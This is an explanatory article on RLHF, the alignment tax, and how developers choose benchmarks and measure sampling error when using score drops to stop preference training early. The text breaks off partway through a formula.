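# Standard benchmarks as early-stopping criteria in RLHF, and the alignment tax they measure

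## Preference training and the capability it can cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It takes a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and adjusts it using a reward that approximates human judgment. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and most developers of large chat models have since used it or a similar method. RLHF can also lower the model's scores on tests of mathematics, code, reading or general knowledge, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Some developers therefore run standard tests, known as benchmarks, during training and stop when the scores fall.

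### How RLHF works

The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. GPT-3 is a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Prompted with a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and related training, answers in two sentences.

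Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model answers questions in roughly the right form.

Next the team built a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to give each answer a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, the training loss is

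$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Only differences between scores carry meaning: each difference is the log odds that a person would pick one answer over the other.

In the last stage the SFT model answers a further 31,000 or so prompts, for which nobody has written or ranked anything. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that answers scoring better than expected become more likely and the rest less so, while it limits how far any one update can go. The whole stage pursues this objective:

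$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the SFT model it started from, and $D$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the current model produces, of the log of how many times as likely each answer is under the current model as under the starting one. It is zero when the two models behave identically. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained too hard against it produces answers that score well but are not good (reward overoptimization).

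The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the starting model. Lambert derives the ideal solution of the objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and differ by 1 in reward. With $\beta = 1$, the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Real training runs don't reach the ideal solution, but a small $\beta$ still lets modest differences in reward change the model's behavior substantially.

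Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. It trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model.

RLHF is now one stage among several. Lambert describes current post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs. These verifiable rewards can be very close to a benchmark, unlike the rewards usually used in preference training.

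### Why scores move when no benchmark is in the reward

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes a cover letter more pleasing also slightly changes the computation it runs on a reading-comprehension question. The training objective doesn't measure whether that change helps or hurts reading comprehension, because it scores only answers to the training prompts.

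Ouyang and colleagues classified 45.6 percent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data as open-ended generation and 11.2 percent as brainstorming. Questions to answer from a supplied text made up 2.6 percent, and extraction tasks 1.9 percent. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. It is therefore not very surprising that InstructGPT's scores dropped on benchmarks for reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation.

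The KL penalty gives less protection than one might expect, because it compares the trained model with its starting point only on the training prompts. A model can stay close to its starting point on requests for stories and emails and still shift on questions that never come up in training, and the penalty doesn't measure that shift.

The reward sometimes reinforces a habit that lowers benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT would hedge on simple questions, and they suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. A careful reader may like a hedge, but it earns no points on a test with one correct answer.

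Because a model uses the same weights for many tasks, preference training can improve its performance on tasks that the training rarely covers, as well as harm it. InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. There is therefore no reason to expect every benchmark score to fall, and developers have to measure to find out which ones did.

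The damage can also come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions, such as north and east, and was then tested with left and right. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy per step on the changed task fell from 80.8 percent to 1.3 percent. With reinforcement learning, it rose to 91.8 percent. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already produces with some probability, so each update stays near its current behavior, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to match outside text, however different that text is from its own. The experiment used one narrow task and a checkable reward, so it doesn't show what happens with a learned reward model and a broad mix of prompts. But it suggests that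 some of the damage people blame on RLHF may have happened during supervised fine-tuning.

### The tax as a difference between two scores

For a given benchmark, the alignment tax is the score of a reference model minus the score of the aligned model:

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{aligned}}$$

A positive value is a loss and a negative value is a gain. The value depends heavily on the choice of reference model.

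Suppose a base model solves 40 percent of the problems on a mathematics test. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to set out its working and finish with a clear answer, and its score rises to 52 percent. After preference training, it scores 47 percent. The tax for post-training as a whole, measured against the base model, is 40 − 47 = −7 points, which is a gain. The preference stage alone, measured against the SFT model, has a tax of 52 − 47 = 5 points, which is a loss.

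Ouyang and colleagues reported regressions relative to GPT-3, the base model, although their KL penalty discouraged drift from the SFT model. That comparison suits a customer choosing between the raw model and the aligned one. The SFT model is the better reference for deciding when to stop a preference-training run, because any gains or losses from supervised fine-tuning occurred before the run began.

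### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than RLHF on language models. The EA Forum's topic page traces it to a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the extra time needed to develop a safe AI, and to a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano, who distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. In this older usage, the tax is any extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, including researchers' time and computing power.

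In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) applied the term "alignment tax" to measurements on language models, under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They tested models with and without a mild intervention, a prompt that steered them toward helpful, honest and harmless answers. On coding problems, small models did worse with the prompt and large ones did better. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for the benchmark drops from RLHF itself, which is how most machine learning papers now use it.

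In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, separates performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. A performance tax exists on a capability when the aligned model performs at a level $Z'$ below the unaligned model's level $Z$. Development taxes are the money, computing power and labor that alignment takes; Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Time-to-deployment taxes are the delay before release, about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Benchmarks run during training can detect only performance taxes, so from here on "alignment tax" means a performance tax.

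Leike also proposes expressing a performance tax as the extra compute the aligned model needs per question to get back to $Z$. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. (The post puts the tax for drawing four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40 percent, though by its own definition the extra compute is 30 percent.) This measure has the advantage of being convertible into money, but it is laborious to estimate, and the usual practice is still to report a plain difference in scores.

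### Why the size of the tax matters

Ouyang and colleagues argued that the alignment tax on future, highly capable systems matters for more than product quality. If aligning a model makes it worse at things people need, people have an incentive to use unaligned models, and a technique with a high tax may never be adopted.

Leike argues that even a 10 percent alignment tax might be prohibitive when several companies sell similar models, because customers who care about one capability can easily switch to whichever model does best on it. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He concedes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. The pressure would be weaker where nobody is competing for customers. If automated alignment work cost 1 percent of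 a new system's development budget, a 1,000 percent tax on that work would raise its share to only 11 percent.

The argument for stopping training when benchmark scores fall assumes that users notice the loss, and often they don't. Classification and question answering, which academic benchmarks mostly test, made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers did with the models. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model can score worse on a translation benchmark and still be the one nearly everyone chooses. But customers who want translation are worse off, and an average preference score will not show it.

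### Whether the tax can be negative

Some people think alignment can increase capability rather than reduce it. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post by the research company AE Studio, argues that the best outcome is an alignment method that makes systems more capable, so that even a developer with no interest in safety has to adopt it. The post offers RLHF as an early, imperfect example, since the leading labs all adopted it, presumably for competitive reasons, and GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version. It also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training reduced capability in models below about 10 billion parameters and increased it in larger ones.

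The first commenter under the post agreed that alignment and capability can advance together but rejected the label "negative alignment tax". The commenter argued that people often complain about refusals from RLHF models, and that an alignment step that makes a system deliberate for longer uses more compute every time it runs. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the commenter added, capability would probably not suffer and might improve. On this view, an alignment tax cannot fall below zero. AE Studio replied that calling refusals a lack of capability was a stretch, given the many other differences between GPT-4 and its base model.

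Much of this dispute again depends on the choice of reference model. AE Studio compares the aligned model with the base model, and RLHF often looks like a gain by that comparison. The commenter compares it with a model that had the same training without the concern for harm, and there the safety part may well reduce capability. Both could be right. The point about refusals seems sound, and benchmarks will partly capture it, since a model that declines a legitimate test question gets it wrong. The point about running costs is weaker for RLHF, which changes a network's weights but not its size. The cost per token stays the same, so the total rises only if answers get longer or the user has to ask again.

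Another commenter objected, more abstractly, that an agent must do worse at one goal if it also has to serve a second. Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, answered that this is a reason to build other agents' interests into the goal from the start. His answer is a hope about future designs, and benchmark scores for current models are little evidence for or against it.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why safety training can either raise or lower a capability. It treats safety and the capability as two directions in the space of a model's internal activations, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. If training shifts the activations a distance $B$ along the safety direction, the capability changes, to a first approximation, by $B\cos\alpha$. At 90 degrees the capability doesn't change, at 60 degrees it rises by $B/2$, and at 120 degrees it falls by $B/2$.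 For a single capability, Young's proposed "tax rate" is $\cos^2\alpha$, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, so it measures how strongly safety and the capability are entangled but not whether the entanglement helps or hurts. The theory assumes that safety and skill are straight-line directions, and Young offers no experiments. It implies that the same training run may raise one benchmark score while lowering another, because the angle can differ between capabilities.

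## Choosing the benchmarks to watch

One training run can raise some scores and lower others, so developers see losses only in the skills they test. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained Russian-language models and tracked, among other tests, GSM8K (arithmetic), HumanEval (code), MMLU (general knowledge), WinoGrande (common sense) and RuBQ (factual questions in Russian). These five tests all date from 2021 or earlier, and each has flaws that affect how to interpret a drop in its score.

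| Benchmark | Test items | What the model gives | Score from guessing | Worth of one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a worked solution ending in a number | about 0% | 0.08 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | a Python function | about 0% | 0.61 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | one of four options | 25% | 0.007 points |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 (validation set) | one of two options | 50% | 0.08 points |
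| RuBQ | 1,200 | a short answer in Russian | about 0% | 0.08 points |

### GSM8K

For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and solvers must find how many are left. The correct answer is 14, but the paper gives 11 because its solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk.

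GSM8K scoring compares only the final number, so a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky result counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2 percent of the problems were broken. *KisMATH* (2025) roughly agrees: it checked where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key and found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers among 1,000 test problems. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, were stricter. They inspected every problem that at least one of several models missed, and out of 300 they removed 26 and corrected one, which is 9 percent, although their introduction gives 5. A corrected version of the whole test set, GSM8K-Platinum, now exists, so there is little reason to use the original for a new project.

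Frontier models had reached about 95 percent by early 2025, and some developers had stopped reporting the score.

A lower GSM8K score means the model reaches the right number less often. It may have become worse at arithmetic or at understanding the word problems, or it may have stopped writing out its steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, it scored 5.2 percent instead of 20.6. Preference training that favors short answers could cause a similar drop without making the model worse at arithmetic.

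### HumanEval

For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 Python problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most published ones. Each problem gives a function's name and a short description with examples. In one, the function must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. The model writes the function body, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's unit tests, 7.7 on average.

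The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For each problem the developer draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ that pass, and averages over problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If three of ten samples pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. Both are worth computing because they can move in opposite directions. During long supervised training on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues saw the share of problems solved in one attempt keep rising while the share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply, because the model's answers had become less varied.

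HumanEval has so few unit tests that some wrong programs pass. HumanEval+ uses 80 times as many, and *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) notes that the extra tests showed many models had been slightly overrated. The ceiling is effectively 100 percent. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), two base models scored 98.8 and 100 before any correction for memorized items. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, treats even HumanEval+ as useful only for comparison with older work.

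A three-point drop on HumanEval amounts to five problems. It is evidence about how well the model writes short, self-contained functions, but only weak evidence about how well it works in a large codebase. The drop can also occur because the model has learned to surround its code with explanation that the scoring script fails to strip out.

### MMLU

MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Lambert's example in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* is a question about US GDP per capita in 1850, in 2011 prices, with options from about \$300 to about \$15,000. He calls this more internet trivia than intelligence, but adds that the scores were a good measure of what models had learned in pretraining.

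A four-option multiple-choice benchmark can be scored in two ways. The first takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which involves no text generation or randomness. In the second, the model writes an answer, usually with some reasoning, and a script extracts the letter. Lambert says the second has been standard for post-trained models since about 2024. It is closer to real use but more easily distorted by formatting. He cites a model whose score fell from 60 percent to nearly zero because of a formatting mismatch. A drop in the second score may therefore mean only that the script can no longer find the letter, while a drop in the first means that the model ranks the options differently.

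The best MMLU scores had passed 90 percent by early 2025. Vendrow and colleagues checked the benchmark's 270 high-school mathematics questions and removed two, one of which asked about a curve without giving its equations. That is a low rate, but mathematics questions like these make up only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and a wrong answer key is easier to spot in mathematics than in history or law.

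### WinoGrande

A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it, for example "The trunk didn't fit in the locker because the _ was too small." Many items have a twin that differs by a word or so, such as "too big" instead of "too small", which reverses the answer. The standard scoring puts each candidate in the blank and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the rest of the sentence.

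Guessing gives 50 percent, so a fall is worse than it looks. If a model knows a share $k$ of the items and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its score is $s = k + (1-k)/m$, which gives

$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

If accuracy on WinoGrande falls from 80 to 75 percent, $k$ then falls from 60 to 50 percent. A five-point drop on MMLU would lower $k$ by only 6.7 points.

People score about 94 percent on WinoGrande, which is a reasonable practical ceiling. While paraphrasing the validation set, *WinoWhat* (2025) found and removed sentences with grammatical errors and other faults. Vendrow and colleagues removed 5 of 200 items from the Winograd set, the smaller, older benchmark that WinoGrande is modeled on.

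The model writes nothing in this test, so a lower score shows only a change in which sentences it rates as plausible. That could happen to a model trained on chat answers even if it doesn't make sillier mistakes in conversation. A steady score is also no evidence that the model still writes sensibly.

### RuBQ and its equivalents in other languages

*RuBQ* (Korablinov and Braslavski, 2020) is a set of 1,500 questions drawn from Russian online quizzes and linked to Wikidata, the free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Typical questions ask who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, or who played Prince Andrei Bolkonsky in Sergei Bondarchuk's film of *War and Peace*. The development set has 300 questions and the test set has 1,200. *RuBQ 2.0* (2021) expanded the total to 2,910 questions and added Wikipedia paragraphs containing the answers to most of them.

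RuBQ was made for systems that turn a question into a database query, and its official scoring compares database entries. A developer who uses it on a language model has to match text instead. Korablinov and Braslavski marked 240 of the test questions as unanswerable because Wikidata lacked the fact, such as the number of bells in the Tower of Pisa. The official scoring would mark a language model wrong for correctly answering "seven", so it is better to use the other 960. Some questions also have several correct answers. The original quiz answer to "Who uses a theodolite for work?" was a geodesist, but cartographers and land surveyors use one too.

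RuBQ has no agreed ceiling for language models. The two database systems tested in 2020 got 16 and 13 percent of the answerable questions right. The lack of a ceiling doesn't matter much for a stopping decision, because the baseline is the SFT model's own score. The quizzes and the dataset are freely available online, so a developer should assume that some of the questions were in the model's pretraining data.

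RuBQ is worth adding because the other four benchmarks are in English. A model can keep its English scores while its Russian gets worse, and a Russian developer's customers would notice. MERA is a larger Russian benchmark, but its makers keep the test answers hidden. *Facilitating large language model Russian adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (2024) points out that this protects against training on the test but requires developers to submit answers online, which can delay evaluation until training has ended. RuBQ's answers are public, so a script can score every checkpoint.

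For another language, the equivalent is a set of questions that native speakers wrote about things people know where the language is spoken, with public answers. TyDi QA has such questions in 11 languages. Translated sets are a second choice. MGSM has 250 GSM8K problems in ten languages, but it tests arithmetic in the language rather than local knowledge. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) came with a revised version of MGSM. Translation quality also varies. Korablinov and Braslavski thought the Russian questions in QALD-9, an 11-language set, looked like ungrammatical machine translation.

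### Saturated benchmarks still have room to fall

A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Lambert puts the usual level at 90 to 95 percent and attributes much of the remaining gap to bad labels. A saturated benchmark can still reveal a loss of ability, since a model at 95 percent on GSM8K has plenty of room to fall. Bad labels also do less harm when comparing scores before and after training than they do on a leaderboard. The script marks an item with a wrong key as wrong both times, so the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

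A saturated benchmark is insensitive to small losses of skill, because a model that finds nearly every problem easy can get slightly worse and still answer correctly. In a simple model where all items are equally hard and the log odds of a correct answer follow skill, a small loss of skill changes the score in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same loss moves the higher score about five times less. Random noise also shrinks, but only by a factor of 2.3, so the smallest loss that stands out from the noise is about 2.3 times as large. Saturated benchmarks are still good for catching serious damage, but a developer who wants to catch slight damage also needs tests on which the SFT model scores in the middle of the range. For a small model, GSM8K may still be one.

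Removing bad questions from a benchmark helps because every new error then comes from the model rather than from a faulty question. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the bad questions from 15 older benchmarks, most of the benchmarks still had real errors from every model tested. In one question, a speaker stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

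### What contamination does to a stopping signal

Contamination means that test items have ended up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked base models for it by giving each one some solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. The paper counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's whole question and reference answer word for word, though neither was in the prompt.

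| Share of test items recited | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

The WinoGrande row probably overstates contamination, because a model can produce an item's twin by copying the sentence in the prompt and changing a word. That would also explain why the row's four figures are so close. A model with low figures on the other benchmarks may still be contaminated, since the test misses paraphrases and anything the model has seen but doesn't reproduce.

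ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2 to 17.2 when every leaked item is marked wrong. The lower score is a floor on the model's ability, because it could presumably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. But a developer who starts from such a model can't easily interpret its GSM8K score during training. Preference training might disturb the memorized text and lower the score with no loss of skill, or leave that text intact and hide a real loss.

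Contamination in the preference data is worse for this purpose, because it raises the score during the run the developer is monitoring. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and HumanEval problems in the instruction set Evol-CodeAlpaca. Developers usually guard against this by searching the training data for word sequences that also occur in the test items and removing the matches before training.

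Another check is to test models on newly written problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set built to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while frontier models showed little or no gap. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that such a gap may also mean that the new problems are harder in some way the matching didn't account for.

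Homemade variants of a benchmark need as much checking as the original. The 2024 study GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant remarks to GSM8K-style problems, and GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a rerun in March 2026 with 945 new remarks, of which a second model judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On the problems with those 117 remarks, the drop was at most about two points.

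Moving to newer benchmarks doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, in February 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or the problem text for some tasks. It also reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, in which at least 59.4 percent of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

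### Putting a suite together

The benchmarks used for early stopping should mostly test skills that the reward doesn't target. If the preference data contains a lot of mathematics, GSM8K measures progress on the training goal, and the capability losses will be in other skills.

The tests should also differ clearly from the training data, even when no test item has leaked. GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) both come with training problems, and Lambert considers it rational for a lab to train on these if it doesn't track the matching test. A model trained on thousands of problems in the test's style may keep its GSM8K score while other kinds of reasoning get worse.

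A benchmark's size matters because random error shrinks as the number of items grows. HumanEval is the weakest of the five in this respect because it has only 164 problems, and drawing several samples per problem only partly makes up for this.

The suite has to run at every checkpoint, so the compute and money each run takes also matter. Scoring MMLU by probabilities takes one short pass per question, whereas a GSM8K solution can run to a few hundred tokens. Lambert mentions that a thorough run of a modern suite for agents can cost over \$100,000, which is too much for a routine check.

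Some of the benchmarks should have the model write its answers. A model that has started to refuse harmless questions, or that no longer finishes its answers, can score as well as before on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers. Multiple-choice tests scored by probability are still worth including because they take little compute and are not affected much by changes in answer format.

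### Cheaper subsets

The simplest way to reduce evaluation compute is to draw one random sample of items and use it for every checkpoint. If each checkpoint got a new sample, a harder one would look like a loss of capability. Random error grows with the square root of the reduction, so cutting MMLU from 14,042 questions to 1,000 reduces compute about 14-fold and makes scores about 3.7 times noisier. Sampling in proportion from each subject prevents the sample from over-representing a subject such as law by chance, but it leaves about 18 questions per subject on average, too few to show which subjects' scores fell. MATH-500 is a ready-made subset of this kind. *SWI* (2025) describes its 500 problems as representative of MATH in difficulty and subject.

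Other methods choose items so that a small set predicts the full score. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used one called Scales++ to shrink the larger ones among its 28 benchmarks, leaving about 19,300 items in total. A well-chosen subset can be more precise than a random one of the same size. But a subset that predicts the scores of ordinary models may be less accurate for a model that training has damaged in an unusual way, so it makes sense to run the full benchmark at the start and before accepting a final checkpoint.

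### What the five leave out

Thede and colleagues found that scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, can stay steady while a model loses other abilities. The five benchmarks also have several large gaps, which other benchmarks can help fill. IFEval tests instruction following, using instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text; Thede and colleagues ran it at 32,000 tokens. BFCL tests tool use by checking whether the model picks the right function and fills in the right arguments. StructFlowBench covers conversations of several turns, and MGSM covers mathematics in languages other than English.

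Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is harder to cover. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, reports it along with accuracy, but the questions are far too hard for most small models, and some of the reference answers are wrong. Lambert cites one that names oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth, although oganesson is synthetic and probably a solid. An easier method is to reuse MMLU, where the probabilities of the four options are already available, and check whether answers given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

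Open recipes have moved away from these five. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, still used MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in 2024, along with IFEval and several others. Lambert lists the run-to-run noise of eight benchmarks for the institute's Olmo 3, released a year later, and MMLU is the only one of the five among them. The rest include MATH, the AIME 2024 competition, LiveCodeBench for code and GPQA for graduate-level science. Harder tests are better for measuring gains, but running them at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the Olmo team averaged 32 attempts at each, so one score requires 960 long solutions. GSM8K has 1,319 different problems with much shorter answers, which makes it the better choice for frequent checks if the model hasn't memorized it.

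## Measuring a drop against sampling error

A checkpoint that scores two points below the SFT model on GSM8K gets 26 more problems wrong. The cause may be lost skill, a slight change in the prompt, or chance. A developer can rule out a changed prompt by giving both models exactly the same test, and can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a drop.

### Holding the test fixed

A benchmark score depends on several settings besides the model:

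- the wording of the prompt
- the chat template, meaning the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's
- the number of solved examples in the prompt
- the sampling temperature
- the token limit
- the script that extracts the answer

If any of these differs between the reference model and the checkpoint, the measured tax includes the effect of that difference.

Temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token; at zero it always takes the most probable one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true/false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. At temperature 1 the model scores 67 percent on average. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier answer and scores 75 percent. A developer who ran the reference model at 0 and the checkpoint at 1 would measure an 8-point tax even if the two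 models were identical. Swapping the temperatures would hide a real 8-point loss. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Lambert adds that reasoning models need a temperature above zero to reach their best scores.

Using the same prompt for both models doesn't always make a comparison fair. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. When base models and their code-specialized versions were given a chat prompt without examples, the specialized versions seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples. The coding models had often wrapped their answers in a program, where the scoring script couldn't find them. The researchers decided to give examples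 only to base models and a plain question to instruction-tuned models. That is probably the fairest way to compare a base model with a chat model, but the difference in scores then depends partly on the prompts. Early stopping mostly avoids this problem, because the SFT model and the checkpoint can both handle a plain chat prompt.

Answer extraction can cause errors even when the prompt suits the model. Harmon and colleagues had to tell models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", without lowercase letters, asterisks or trailing spaces, because the standard scripts sometimes failed otherwise. As a check, they had a second language model read the answers instead. The overall trends held, but the model that had seemed to forget the most looked less extreme. Thede and colleagues measure the parse rate, the share of answers in the required format, separately from accuracy. Recording it takes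 almost no extra compute, and if it falls, the accuracy figure may be misleading.

A token limit can create a tax if preference training makes answers longer. Suppose the limit is 512 tokens, and solutions average 300 tokens for the SFT model and 450 for the checkpoint. Many more of the checkpoint's solutions will run past the limit and count as wrong. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens and never needed more. Time limits work the same way in tests of agents. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, when it had three to five times as long.

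The software that runs the model can also change its score. Lambert describes three bugs in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that kept the success rate of Kimi K2's tool calls below 20 percent. Fixing them raised it to 99.9 percent with the same weights. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, saw a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B score 17.7 percent where the original scored 57.2. They suspected a vLLM bug, because the drop was much smaller in other software. If the software changes during a training run, the developer should evaluate the reference model again before comparing anything with it.

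### The standard error of one score

Even with identical settings, a score from a limited number of items is only an estimate. The usual approach treats a benchmark's items as a random sample of all the questions that could test the same skill. If the model would answer a share $p$ of those questions correctly, each item contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the score is

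$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95 percent of the time. The scores in this table are illustrative, and the RuBQ row leaves out the unanswerable questions.

| Benchmark | Items | Assumed score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 70% | 3.6 points | ±7.0 |
| RuBQ | 960 | 40% | 1.6 points | ±3.1 |
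| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 75% | 1.2 points | ±2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 85% | 1.0 points | ±1.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 80% | 0.3 points | ±0.7 |

The formula assumes that items are independent, but some benchmarks contain related items. MGSM repeats each problem in ten languages, so a model that can't solve a problem in German will probably fail it in French too. When Miller allowed for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. WinoGrande's twin sentences should have a similar but smaller effect, because each group has only two items. Treating each group of related items as the unit of sampling corrects the standard error.

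### Comparing the two models item by item

The checkpoint and the SFT model answer the same questions and mostly get the same ones wrong. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores are lower, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction. Combining the two standard errors as $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$ would be correct if the models answered different questions, but here it overstates the error of the difference.

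The paired comparison uses only the items on which the two models differ. Let $b$ be the number that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. Give each item a value $d$ of 1 if the checkpoint loses it, −1 if the checkpoint gains it and 0 if nothing changes. The average of $d$ is the drop, $(b-c)/n$, and its variance per item is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2.$$

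If training has made no difference to accuracy, losses and gains are equally likely and the second term is zero on average. The standard error of the drop is then $\sqrt{b+c}\,/\,n$, and the number of standard errors by which the drop differs from zero is

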